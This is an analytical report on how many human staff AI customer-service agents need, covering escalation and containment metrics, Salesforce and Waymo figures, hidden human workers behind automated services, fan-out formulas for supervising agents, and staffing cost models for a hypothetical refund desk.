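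Planted errors are still worth using because they let a company measure the catch rate, which an audit needs. If staff find 24 of 30 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, give or take 14 points. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, since operators would stop trusting the computer. A company can reduce that risk by telling staff that the audit queue contains test cases. It must also make sure that no planted refund is paid.

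These studies also did not test rotation. Shorter review periods could plausibly help, given the half-hour limit on vigilance and the decline among Anthropic's testers. A company could find out by comparing how many planted errors staff catch early and late in a review period.

### Do staff lose the skill to judge?

Bainbridge argued that people who only monitor a process gradually lose the ability to run it, because physical control skills deteriorate without use and people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. An operator who was once experienced but has spent years monitoring may therefore be out of practice when something goes wrong. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills that operators had learned from manual control, which the next generation of operators would not have.

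The recent experiments show that skill helps people catch errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience also reduced the harm from wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment. But these studies compared people with different levels of skill and did not follow anyone long enough to see whether their skill declined. One person interviewed in Dissanayake and colleagues' study described getting "rusty" from having AI write everything, but this was a personal impression.

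It is still conjecture that refund staff who see only exceptions will get worse at judging ordinary cases. They get plenty of practice with difficult ones, and Bainbridge accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms stay experienced through their normal work. The risk is probably greatest where exceptions are rare, or where new staff have never handled a routine refund. To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on work in each shift, or practice on a simulator. Refund staff could decide some of the audited cases themselves before seeing the agent's decision, which would give them practice with ordinary refunds and reduce automation bias in the audit.

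## What share of cases needs no person, and what does the figure leave out?

In most of the figures that Salesforce and its customers report, AI customer service agents complete between 45% and 85% of cases without a person. The share of all cases that need no staff work is usually lower, because these figures tend to cover only the cases an AI agent received, and some count people who gave up as having been helped.

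### Four rates from the same 100 contacts

Companies describe automation with at least four rates and often use the names loosely. The earlier example of 100 refund requests shows how far these rates can differ. Routing sends 10 requests straight to staff. Agents start the other 90 and pass 18 to staff, so 72 customers never reach a person in that conversation. Suppose 12 of the 72 give up before they get an answer. Another 10 get an answer that does not solve the problem, write again within a week and then need help from staff. Agents solve the problem for the remaining 50, and staff audit 2 of those cases.

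| Rate | What it counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Conversations with the agent that end without a transfer | 72 / 90 | 80% |
| Deflection | Contacts that the agent keeps away from staff, out of all contacts | 72 / 100 | 72% |
| Resolution | Conversations with the agent that solve the problem | 50 / 90 | 56% |
| Straight-through processing | All contacts completed with no human work at any stage | 48 / 100 | 48% |

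The straight-through processing rate was 70% when every case the agent closed counted as complete. Staff would handle 38 of the 100 requests: the 10 direct requests, the 18 escalations and the 10 customers who came back. They would also have 2 audits to do. A manager who applied the containment rate to all 100 requests would expect staff to handle only 20.

Abandoned chats are hard to classify. A customer who closes the window may have found the answer, may be about to phone instead, or may have given up on a refund, and the chat record looks the same in all three cases. Repeat contacts are easier to count, but a high rate doesn't show that an agent is at fault unless staff do better on similar cases. On Taobao, Wang and colleagues found that customers came back about the same issue within seven days after 43% of chats, and staff had handled nearly all of those chats without an agent.

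Another problem with deflection is that it depends on what customers would have done without the agent. If 20 of the 100 would have read a help page instead of contacting anyone, staff would have received 80 requests. They now receive 38, so the agent has saved them 42 requests, not 72.

Published figures for three Salesforce customers measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the customers' agents. Reddit "deflected" 46% of support cases, according to CMSWire. The jewellery brand Pandora's agent handles 60% of *routine* requests at peak times, according to Salesforce (2026). CXM's *Salesforce’s AI Agents Now Handle Double the Volume of Its Human Ones* reports that a college savings provider's agent manages 75% of calls during business hours and all calls outside them. Pandora's agent could handle a smaller share of all requests than Reddit's, depending on how many requests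 Pandora considers routine.

### A steady 32% escalation rate

The broadest recent figure comes from Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index*, published in August 2026, which reports that agents passed 32% of customer service chats to staff. Salesforce reports that this rate held steady while the number of chats grew 170-fold. The data covers February 2025 to April 2026 and comes from businesses on Agentforce, the company's platform for building agents.

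If the escalation rate stays at 32% while volume grows 170-fold, escalations grow 170-fold too. A company that went from 1,000 agent chats a month to 170,000 would go from 320 escalations to 54,400. Whether it needed more staff would depend on how many of the added chats its staff used to handle.

Salesforce reports 170 times more chats in its announcement, but on a summary page it reports that the *share* of service sessions handled by agents rose more than 170-fold. A share cannot exceed 100%, so the second description implies that agents handled less than 0.6% of sessions at the start. Either way, the starting volume was small, and the escalation rate for the early months may be based on relatively few chats.

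Salesforce also says that agents "solved" 7 out of 10 chats. That is close to the 68% of chats that did not escalate, so the company appears to count every chat without a transfer as solved. This is containment rather than resolution, as the table defines those terms.

The sample favours agents that work because it includes only businesses that had agents in live use in every month of the period. It excludes any business that tried an agent, found that it escalated too much and switched it off, as well as any that started in the summer of 2025. Salesforce sells the product, and for one version it charges only when the agent resolves an issue by itself, according to Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Announces Pre-Packaged Agentforce Help Agent with Pay-Per-Resolution Pricing Model*. For that version, a generous definition of "resolves" would raise both the success rate and the customer's bill,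 although the higher bill would also give customers a reason to check whether issues had been resolved.

None of this makes the 32% wrong for the businesses in the sample. The figure is also compatible with agents having improved. The average agent could use six skills at the end of 2025, up from two at the start, so businesses may have given their agents harder cases as the agents improved. Salesforce's "agentic work unit" counts the tasks that agents complete, and CX Dive notes a related criticism, that this count does not show whether a business earned more or spent less.

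### Salesforce's own help site

Salesforce has used Agentforce on its own help site since October 2024. Its *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations* (2025) gave a resolution rate of more than 84% for questions that came through the agent. In July 2025, Tredger (2025) reported a rate of 85%, with 5% of cases escalated. After 1.7 million conversations, Salesforce put resolution at about 76%, with escalation still at 5%. *Agentforce's 2.6M Support Chats at 63% Resolution Set the Benchmark* (2026), a marketing blog post, cites an April 2026 Salesforce report that put the rate at 63% after 2.6 million conversations.

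The resolution rate therefore seems to have fallen as the agent took on more work. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the Japanese version. Salesforce reported a rate of 86% after 12,000 conversations, then updated the same post to 77% after more than 50,000. Early users may have asked easier questions, or Salesforce may have changed how it measures resolution. Either way, a rate from the first weeks of a launch is a poor basis for a staffing plan.

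People also say that Salesforce handles 96% of its own support autonomously, which is far higher than any of the resolution rates above. The 96% is most likely a containment rate, because if the agent escalates 5% of conversations, the other 95% end without a transfer. A containment rate also counts the 19% of conversations, about 320,000 of the 1.7 million, that were neither resolved (76%) nor escalated (5%). Some of those customers may have left satisfied without confirming it, and others may have opened a support case by another route.

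Salesforce's help site escalates 5% of conversations, while businesses in the index escalate 32%. The index explicitly rules out using it to draw conclusions about Salesforce's own performance. One plausible reason for the gap is that many visitors to a software company's help site want an explanation that already exists in an article, while a shop's customers more often want someone to change an order or pay them. Salesforce also worked to lower its rate, which was 26% at launch.

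Even the resolution rate covers only conversations with the agent. The agent held 1.7 million conversations while staff worked on 1.3 million cases that were more complex. If the two counts cover the same period and the staff's cases include the escalated conversations, there were about 2.9 million contacts, and the agent resolved about 1.3 million of them, or 44%. CXM reported that by spring 2026 the agent was handling twice as many inquiries as staff, so staff still handled about a third.

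The effect on staff work was smaller still, at least at first. In mid-2025, VentureBeat reported that the agent resolved 84% of queries but that the number of support cases had fallen by only 5%. Salesforce reports around two million support requests a year, or 1.5 million in the nine months since launch, so a 5% fall would be about 75,000 cases. The agent had resolved some 840,000 of roughly a million conversations by then, which suggests that only about one resolved conversation in eleven replaced a case for staff. This estimate is rough, because demand may have grown and the 5% may describe only the latest months. A low figure is plausible, though, because the help site gets more than 60 million visits a year, and many people who asked the agent would probably otherwise have searched for the answer themselves.

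### Cases that the agent never receives

The share can be tiny when a company offers its agent few cases. On Taobao, only 5.8% of chats were eligible for the agent, and 35% of those it ran never escalated. If it had run every eligible chat at that rate, the share of all chats it finished alone would have been

0.058 × 0.35 = 0.020, or about 2%

Even a perfect agent could not have finished more than 5.8% of all chats. If Alibaba had made half of all chats eligible and the agent had still finished 35% of those, it would have finished 17.5% of the total. The real figure would probably have been lower because the added chats would have been less standard, but coverage clearly limited this agent more than its escalation rate did.

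The 2% figure is too high in one sense. Staff could watch the agent's chats on a screen, and any time they spent watching was human work. Some customers also came back. If this happened as often after chats the agent handled alone as after the average chat, the agent settled only about 1.2% of chats for good.

The 2% may also understate the share of all customers who needed no staff. Before the experiment, a simpler chatbot with fixed rules tried to solve each problem, and only the unsolved ones went to staff. Suppose it still did so during the experiment and solved half of all problems. Of every 100 customers, the chatbot would then have helped 50 and the agent 1 (2% of the remaining 50), so 51% would have needed no staff. A company that replaces an old chatbot with an agent should check which contacts the old rate included before comparing the two rates.

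### Claims, payments and invoices

Companies have tried for decades to process claims, payments and invoices without people, so these tasks show how the share of cases that needs no person changes over a longer period.

Health insurance claims are the closest to a refund agent's work, since each requires a decision about whether to pay. In surveys by America's Health Insurance Plans, the insurers' trade association, the share of claims that software decided without a person rose from a little over a third in 2002 to about four-fifths in 2011. Both shares are of all the claims the surveyed insurers processed. The figures are old and come from the industry, but they suggest that a rise of about 40 percentage points took most of a decade, even with standard codes for diagnoses and treatments.

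Doctors and hospitals submit about 98% of American medical claims electronically, according to the yearly index from CAQH, a non-profit that tracks administrative work in health care, but a claim that arrives electronically may still need a person to decide it. The share of claims that software decides can also leave out human work, because it includes automatic refusals. If a doctor's office spends an hour appealing a refusal, that share does not change unless the insurer counts the appeal against the original claim.

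For American bank transfers, the clearest official figures are limits on failures. Nacha writes the rules for the Automated Clearing House, the network that carries direct deposits and direct debits. Since 2015 it has been able to open an inquiry if more than 3% of the debits a company sends are returned for administrative reasons, such as a closed account or a wrong account number. By contrast, a 3% exception rate would be exceptionally good for a refund agent. The two rates are not quite comparable, since a payment that doesn't fail may still have needed a person to check it for fraud. The network has also had since the 1970s to reach this standard.

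The share is much lower for invoices. In recent years, surveys of accounts payable departments by the research firm Ardent Partners have put the average straight-through processing rate at around a third of invoices, although software for the job has been on sale for more than 20 years.

The difference probably comes from how much agreement each process requires. A direct debit has a few fields in a fixed format, and the bank only has to check the account and the balance. An invoice has to match an order and a delivery, and every supplier may lay it out differently. Agents built on language models can read the different layouts, which removes one old obstacle, but they can't make a supplier and a buyer agree on whether 40 boxes arrived or 38. A disputed refund presents the same difficulty.

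### Staff whom customers do not see

A service can also look more automated than it is because the people who complete the work are somewhere else.

Presto Automation sold American restaurant chains a system that takes drive-through orders by voice. It promoted the system as taking more than 95% of orders without help from restaurant staff. In filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in late 2023, Presto disclosed that workers in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders. Both figures could be true, because the workers abroad were not restaurant staff. In January 2025 the commission found that Presto had misled investors by claiming that the system eliminated human order-taking. A restaurant could still save wages with such a system, but anyone planning staffing for the whole operation would have to count the workers abroad too.

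The Information reported in April 2024 that more than 1,000 people in India worked on Just Walk Out, Amazon's system of cameras and sensors that lets shoppers leave a shop without stopping at a till. It also reported that about 700 of every 1,000 sales needed a human review in 2022, against a target of 20 to 50. Amazon called the account inaccurate. It said that staff mainly label recorded video to train the system and check the small minority of visits where the system's result is uncertain, and that nobody watches shoppers live to write their receipts. Amazon did not publish a review rate, so outsiders can't tell how small that minority is. Even if 700 sales did need a review, checking a short clip of each may take much less time than serving a customer at a till.

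In 2019, *A quarter of Google Duplex calls are actually placed by humans* reported that, by Google's own figure, people placed about a quarter of the calls for its restaurant booking service. According to The New York Times, people also stepped in on about 15% of the calls that the software started. The software therefore completed about 64% of calls alone (0.75 × 0.85). Reporting only one of these figures would have made the service look more automated than it was.

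Meta tested the same approach with Muse, an AI assistant that can phone businesses for its users. On 22 September, Paul (2026), in *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, reported for Reuters that contractors were placing some of the calls. The same day, Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, quoted the internal post announcing the "human agent layer". Meta had enabled it for half of its employees, and one tester learned only after the call that a person had made it. Employees worried that contractors would see private information.

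A Meta vice president wrote that some tests with people had success rates of 95% to 98%, compared with an unspecified lower rate for AI alone. Part of the gap may have arisen because some businesses refuse to deal with an AI, regardless of its ability. One employee complained that an insurance company kept hanging up on Muse when it learned that Muse was an AI. A more capable model may not reduce exceptions of this kind.

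Meta withdrew the feature after the complaints and told Reuters that it would release it only with proper disclosures. In November it opened Muse's calls to all paying subscribers in the United States, according to *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026), which does not mention whether people place any of the calls. Koebler could not establish how often people had placed calls during the test. Paul notes that the company, then called Facebook, tried an assistant called "M" a decade earlier, and that people reportedly did about 70% of its tasks.

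Other companies are open about using people. *Людей дратує коли їм дзвонить ШІ агент, частина компаній повертає людей-операторів* (Сизов, 2026) retells in Ukrainian a CNBC report from around the start of November 2026 about three startups that pass tasks from consumer agents to people. Duckbill sells this as a service to other companies that build agents. It splits a task into pieces small enough for an average adult to do reliably and gives them to contract workers. At Wajo AI, people handle phone calls and solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out.

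Marissa Mayer, who runs the third startup, Dazzle AI, described a customer who was having a broken window repaired and shopping for a glass tabletop. The agent confused the two pieces of glass and tried to work out whether the tabletop would fit in the window. Dazzle's software flagged the task, and a person sorted it out in seconds. Mayer argued that the agent would have used an absurd amount of computing and might never have solved the problem. That is a reason to keep people involved even where an agent could eventually finish. But all three executives sell services that depend on such people, and the report does not give the share of tasks that reach a person.

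## How many agents can one person supervise?

One person can supervise from a few agents to several dozen, depending on how often each agent needs help and how long each request takes. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had about 43 vehicles for every remote staff member on duty in February 2026. Someone who has to check each agent's work closely may manage only three or four at once.

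### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study robot teams use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculated it from two times: how long a robot works acceptably when nobody attends to it, and how much attention it then needs. Suppose an agent runs for 28 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of a person's time. It takes up 2 minutes in every 30, so one person could look after 15 agents:

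28 / 2 + 1 = 15

The 1 is the agent that the person is attending to while the other 14 work.

If each agent ran for 58 minutes instead of 28, the number one person could supervise would double to 30. Cutting the attention each agent needs from 2 minutes to 1 would have almost the same effect, raising the number to 29. Goodrich and Olsen's *Seven Principles of Efficient Human Robot Interaction* mostly emphasizes reducing the attention needed, through better interfaces.

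But the two times are connected. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic, which might work alone for much longer but could take so long to instruct that fan-out falls. With an office agent, the extra work may come at the end, because a person who lets it run for three hours may then need far more than 2 minutes to check what it did.

### Why the formula gives an upper limit

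One person could keep 15 agents running only if the agents took turns asking for help and the person never paused. In practice, requests overlap. Suppose the time an agent works between requests and the time the person takes to handle one both vary randomly, following exponential distributions. Under a standard queueing model, each request would then wait about 5 minutes on average. About 12 of the 15 agents would be working at any moment, and the person would be busy 85% of the time.

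That is too busy for good work. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the same queueing model, a person can stay below that limit with about 11 agents.

Each agent may also need more attention as the number of agents grows. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* divides the time a person spends on a robot into four parts: finding the robot that most needs help, recalling what it was doing, solving the problem and giving the command. Finding the robot takes longer when there are more of them, and recalling what it was doing takes longer when their situations differ more. If the time each agent needs rose from 2 minutes to 3, fan-out would fall from 15 to about 10.

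People also leave robots alone for less time than they could. Olsen and Wood first estimated how long users would leave simulated robots alone by measuring how long the robots could run before getting stuck, but these estimates were consistently too high. Users stepped in when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, or gave it short instructions because they did not trust it with long ones. An agent that staff distrust will therefore have a low fan-out even if it rarely needs help.

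Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the formula. If each request waits 2 minutes before the person deals with it, the answer falls to 8:

28 / (2 + 2) + 1 = 8

This counts the time an agent spends waiting as time the person spends working. That is reasonable if the person is idle because they haven't noticed the request. But if the agent is waiting because the person is helping another agent, the formula counts the same minutes twice, and its result of 8 is too low.

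In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, twelve people each supervised four simulated military aircraft, whose missions changed as they flew. Most of the waiting came from problems that nobody had noticed, which caused delays averaging 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing. Including these delays lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that supported the person.

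The 36% drop occurred with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. So lapses of attention reduced capacity even when people handled only exceptions. Another version recommended schedule changes, and its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected aircraft that needed them.

Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Everyone supervised four aircraft, so the study estimated a limit from delays rather than by adding aircraft until people failed. Cummings and Mitchell present even their adjusted formula as an upper limit, not a prediction.

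### Waymo's 43 vehicles per seat

The best-documented case outside the laboratory is Waymo. *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that on 17 February the company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which provided over 400,000 rides and drove over 4 million miles a week. Staff answer specific questions from the vehicles rather than watching them continuously, and a vehicle's software can accept or reject their advice.

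Several other quantities follow from these figures if the 70 seats are filled all 168 hours of the week and each employee works 35 productive hours.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per seat | 3,000 / 70 | 43 |
| Staff-hours per week | 70 × 168 | 11,760 |
| Rides per staff-hour | 400,000 / 11,760 | 34 |
| Staffed time per ride | 60 / 34 | 1.8 minutes |
| Miles per staff-hour | 4,000,000 / 11,760 | 340 |
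| Employees needed | 11,760 / 35 | 336 |
| Vehicles per employee | 3,000 / 336 | 9 |

The two supervision ratios, 43 and 9 vehicles per employee, describe the same operation. A company that budgeted for one employee per 43 vehicles would have about a fifth of the people it needed.

The 43 also includes vehicles that are parked, charging or being cleaned. Waymo's fleet drives a combined total of about 23,800 miles in an average hour. If a moving vehicle averages 15 miles an hour, which is a guess for city traffic, about 1,600 vehicles are moving at a typical moment, or 23 per seat. The number will be higher in the evening and lower before dawn. The average also doesn't show surges in requests during emergencies, such as the one caused by the San Francisco power cut.

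The 1.8 minutes of staffed time per ride includes time staff spend waiting for requests, so the help itself takes less. It also covers trips without a passenger, which can need help too. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger, so miles are a better measure of the workload than rides.

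The ratio of vehicles to staff rules out staff secretly driving the vehicles, since one person can't drive 23 at once, but it doesn't show much about how often the vehicles ask for help. At 43 vehicles per seat, staff who spend 70% of their time on requests could answer one for every 4 miles driven if each request takes 30 seconds, but only one for every 24 miles if each takes 3 minutes. Human Progress quotes a trade newsletter which argues that 70 people can cover 3,000 vehicles only because the system handles the vast majority of driving situations without asking anyone. The ratio alone is weak evidence for that.

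Waymo has grown a great deal since February. In September it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, according to Hubbard, or about 357,000 a week in that state alone. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas with commercial service on 1 September and noted that Waymo does not disclose exact fleet sizes. Waymo does not appear to have published a newer staff count, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ratio has risen. Expansion could raise or lower it. Better software should reduce requests, but The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes vehicles that keep encountering situations they are not programmed to handle as Waymo enters more cities.

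### What the other operators disclosed

Waymo released its figures on the day it answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey. In February 2026, Markey had asked seven developers of self-driving vehicles how their remote staff work. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, says that all seven refused to disclose how often staff intervene and that no federal standards govern this work. The companies' letters also don't state a ratio of staff to vehicles. Waymo called its ratio confidential, but an average can be calculated from the two counts it published.

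The letters give more detail about shifts. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, work 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week. That averages 42 hours a week, so four people can cover a seat around the clock, not counting breaks and leave. At May Mobility, which runs shuttles and taxis, most staff are present for 8 hours and 15 minutes a day and actively work for 6 hours and 55 minutes of it. Active work over five days comes to 34.6 hours, close to the 35 assumed for Waymo, though holidays, illness and training would reduce it further.

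Remote staff at the seven companies do different jobs. Those at Motional mostly approve the path a vehicle proposes or suggest another. Tesla's can, as a last resort, drive a vehicle remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, and while they do, they can handle only that vehicle, a fan-out of 1. If two companies received the same number of requests, the one whose staff often had to drive would need many more people than the one whose staff mostly answered yes-or-no questions.

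The mix of requests also changes as the software improves. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by March 2026. This suggests that a ratio measured in 2022 would be a poor guide to Motional's staffing in 2026. Motional gave only the shares, so it is unclear whether the total number of requests fell.

Waymo wrote in its letter that requests per mile had fallen materially, again without giving figures. It added that a vehicle may ask for help even when it could proceed confidently, that it keeps driving in the meantime, and that it resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. A needless request therefore doesn't make the passenger wait, though it may still take up staff time if someone has started to look at the problem. A refund agent could similarly ask about a doubtful detail early and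 carry on with steps it can undo.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says it tracks how busy its remote staff are and can transfer work to another centre, call in more people or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis lets it adjust the supervision ratio during the day. An office could similarly let its agents start fewer cases when the queue for staff grows, though its customers would wait longer.

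Having each person supervise more vehicles is of little value if the answers they give are wrong. Markey's office cites a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote staff member. The vehicle was able to reject bad advice, but that did not prevent the error. One incident doesn't show that staff were overloaded, but it does show why a company should measure accuracy as well as the number of vehicles per person. On 31 March, Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported that Markey had asked the US road safety regulator to investigate and was working on legislation.

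### Ratios set by regulators

In China, the number of vehicles one person supervises has depended partly on regulation. The Ministry of Transport's trial safety guidelines of December 2023 allowed fully driverless taxis to operate in designated areas if the city government agreed and there was at least one remote safety worker for every three vehicles. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles running around the clock would need at least 1,000 of these workers on duty at all times, or about 4,800 employees working 35 hours a week, regardless of how often the vehicles needed help.

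According to the newsletter that Human Progress quotes, China has since loosened the requirement. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, had reportedly reached 20 vehicles per remote operator by early 2025 and was aiming for 30 by the end of that year. The newsletter concludes that Waymo, at 43, is well ahead.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Waymo's figure of 43 vehicles per seat counts its whole fleet, and on the rough estimate above, only about 23 of those are moving at a typical moment. If Pony.ai counts only vehicles in service, the two companies' ratios may be close. Their staff may also have different duties, and a person who has to watch assigned vehicles can cover fewer than one who only answers requests. A legal staffing minimum therefore doesn't necessarily reflect how many people the technology needs.

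### Agents in the office

No figures like Waymo's are in common use for office agents, but the ratio has a popular name. In 2025 Microsoft proposed that companies track a "human-agent ratio" and look for the best balance of people and agents. It expected the best balance to vary by task, process and industry, and warned that too many agents could overwhelm employees.

Microsoft's evidence does not establish what the ratio should be. Its main example is a data scientist with three agents, one that collects new research every day, one that helps with statistics and one that drafts briefs. This shows how many agents one person found useful, not how many he could supervise. Microsoft also cites an experiment with nearly 800 Procter & Gamble employees, in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. This is evidence that AI helped with product ideas, but the experiment did not test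 how many agents a person can supervise.

Counts of agents per employee need similar care. If a company puts 10 people in charge of 500 agents, each person nominally supervises 50. But if 400 of the agents run only once a month and nobody reads the results of another 50, the 10 people supervise only 50 agents, or 5 each. Surveys that ask managers how many agents they oversee have the same problem, because managers can report how many they are responsible for without knowing how many they could check.

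The number of agents is somewhat arbitrary in an office, because software can start a new copy of an agent for every case. Suppose agents start all 1,000 cases that the refund desk gets each hour and escalate 150. At 6 minutes each, the escalations take 15 hours of staff work an hour, which needs about 19 seats at 80% occupancy. If an agent spends 6 minutes on a case, about 100 agents are running at any moment, or about 5 per seat. If a faster model finishes in 1 minute, only about 17 are running and the ratio drops below 1, although the staff's workload is the same.

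Fan-out also assumes that the goal is to keep robots busy, which makes sense when each one is an expensive machine but may not apply here. A software agent waiting for an approval costs very little, and the company can start another in the meantime. The delay hurts the customer instead. A refund desk should therefore set its staffing by how long customers can reasonably wait, and use cases per staff-hour to compare its performance over time.

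The formula is more useful for coding and research, where one person gives several agents long tasks and checks each result. None of the review studies described earlier tested people who were running several agents at once, but the one on short programs gives times to put into the formula: 5.8 minutes per task for people who missed a hidden defect and 10.8 for those who fixed it. Suppose each agent works alone for 28 minutes between reviews:

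28 / 5.8 + 1 = 5.8

28 / 10.8 + 1 = 3.6

By this estimate, a person who checks quickly could run almost six agents, while one who checks for as long as the successful participants did could run fewer than four. The gap is only a rough guide because those times include more than checking, but it shows how a company could have each person supervise more agents by letting more errors through.

The Taobao experiment measured people supervising AI agents in customer service during real work, but there were only about two agent-run chats per person a day, far too few to show how many one person can supervise.

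A company can measure how many agents one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich describe two methods for robots. The first is to give people more and more robots until the team's output stops rising, which is realistic but takes many trials. The second is to give people more robots than they can handle and count how many are working effectively on average. The second method is risky for office agents because, as Olsen and Goodrich note of robots, one can appear to make rapid progress while heading into a dead end. For example, a coding agent building the wrong feature would count as working.

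The first method is therefore safer. A company could assign staff at random to run two, four or eight agents and compare how many correct results they produce per hour. It should also plant some errors, because the number of finished tasks could keep rising after people stop checking them properly. If the tasks change, the company should repeat the test, because both times in the formula will probably change too.

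The same two times explain why a ratio from one job can't be used to staff another. If each agent makes r requests an hour and each takes h minutes, one seat can cover

60 × occupancy / (r × h)

agents. An agent that makes two requests an hour of 2 minutes each gives 15 at full occupancy and about 10 at 70%. If an improved agent asks half as often but only about problems that take twice as long, the ratio does not change at all.

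If the manager of the refund desk adopted Waymo's ratio of 43 agents per seat, the desk would have three seats for its 100 agents. The agents would send those three people 150 cases an hour. At six minutes per case and 80% occupancy, three people can handle 24.

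## How do exceptions determine the number of staff?

The number of staff depends on the hours of work that exceptions bring, which can fall much less than the number of cases staff handle. If agents complete 68% of the refund desk's cases, the desk needs only about 45% fewer seats, because the cases left for staff take longer. Splitting staff into small teams, or keeping enough people for surges, reduces the saving further.

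### The staffing formula

A desk where agents start every case needs staff for the exceptions, for audits and for upkeep of the agents:

seats = cases per hour × escalation rate × minutes per exception / 60 / occupancy + audits + upkeep

Without agents, the refund desk handles 1,000 cases an hour at 6 minutes each and needs 125 seats at 80% occupancy. Suppose agents escalate 32% of cases to staff, the rate Salesforce reports for its customers. If those cases also took 6 minutes each, the desk would need 40 seats, 68% fewer.

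But agents mostly finish the easy cases. Suppose the hardest 32% take 10 minutes and the rest 4.1, which still averages 6. Then the exceptions need

1,000 × 0.32 × 10 / 60 / 0.8 = 66.7 seats

Auditing 5% of the 680 automated cases, at 3 minutes each, takes another 2.1 seats. This brings the total to 68.8 seats, 45% fewer than before, although the agents now handle 68% of the cases.

This effect predates AI agents. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum (2003), in *Telephone Call Centers*, noted that when callers serve themselves through an automated phone menu, both the number and the average length of the remaining calls change. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) makes the general point that if the 20% of cases that stay with people take twice as long as the average case, 40% of the work stays too. Companies reinforce the effect by automating common requests first. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer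 Service Operations*, describe a support provider whose engineers train its chatbots on the most frequent questions and gradually add rarer, more complex ones.

The 10 minutes is an assumption and could be too high or too low. Wang and colleagues found that escalated chats on Taobao lasted longer, but these chats may have needed less staff work. The time also depends on what staff think their job is. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) models physicians whose choice between quickly confirming an AI's diagnosis and making their own depends on their contract. Refund staff will probably take longer over each exception if they are held responsible for every error.

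The table shows how the result changes, with audits included.

| Desk | Seats | Fall from 125 |
|---|---|---|
| 32% escalated, 10 minutes each | 68.8 | 45% |
| Exceptions take 6 minutes | 42.1 | 66% |
| Exceptions take 15 minutes | 102.1 | 18% |
| 20% escalated, 10 minutes each | 44.2 | 65% |
| 20% escalated, 12 minutes each | 52.5 | 58% |
| 32% escalated, 10 minutes each, 50% more cases | 103.2 | 17% |

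The fifth row is more realistic than the fourth, because an agent that improves will probably take over the easier exceptions first and leave the slower ones. An agent that answers immediately at any hour may also attract requests that customers would not otherwise have made. If the mix of cases stayed the same, an 82% increase in volume would bring the desk back to 125 seats.

### Upkeep and cost per case

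Someone has to update the agents' rules, test changes and find out why cases failed. The amount of this work depends more on how often policies and systems change than on the number of cases. Dada and colleagues report the same pattern at a chatbot provider, whose clients pay engineers to train a bot that can then handle an almost unlimited number of requests. The provider described maintenance costs as minimal, but their interviews date from 2022, and agents that pay out money probably need more upkeep than chatbots that answer questions.

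If the refund desk needs three people for upkeep, the total rises to 71.8 and the saving falls from 45% to 43%. A desk with 100 cases an hour would need the same three people, so it would go from 12.5 seats to 9.9, a saving of only 21%. Small operations therefore gain less from agents unless they can share the upkeep, for example by buying a standard agent from a supplier.

At $60 an hour, the original 125 seats cost $7.50 per case, and the 68.8 seats needed with agents cost $4.13. If the upkeep staff cost $100 an hour each and the agents' computing costs 50 cents a case, the total with agents is $4.93 per case, or 34% less than before. Errors do not change the comparison if agents and staff are each wrong 3% of the time, since the desk then makes about 30 errors an hour either way.

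In many of the call centres that Gans and colleagues describe, more than half of the employees left each year, and hiring and training a replacement took at least two or three months. A company that cuts too many people because the first month went well therefore can't replace them quickly.

### When fewer escalations cost more

In practice, lowering the escalation rate saves money only if the extra errors cost less than the staff time saved. The staffing formula shows a saving either way.

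On the refund desk, an exception takes 10 minutes of work and costs $12.50, including pay for the time staff spend waiting between cases. An error costs $60, and staff make one in 3% of cases. Suppose the company lowers the agents' confidence threshold in steps. With each step, the agents handle another 50 cases an hour instead of passing them to staff. Each new group has lower confidence scores than the last, and so more errors.

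| Escalation rate | Agents' error rate on the added cases | Staff time saved per hour | Cost of extra errors per hour | Net gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% to 27% | 10% | $625 | $210 | $415 |
| 27% to 22% | 20% | $625 | $510 | $115 |
| 22% to 17% | 30% | $625 | $810 | −$185 |
| 17% to 12% | 40% | $625 | $1,110 | −$485 |

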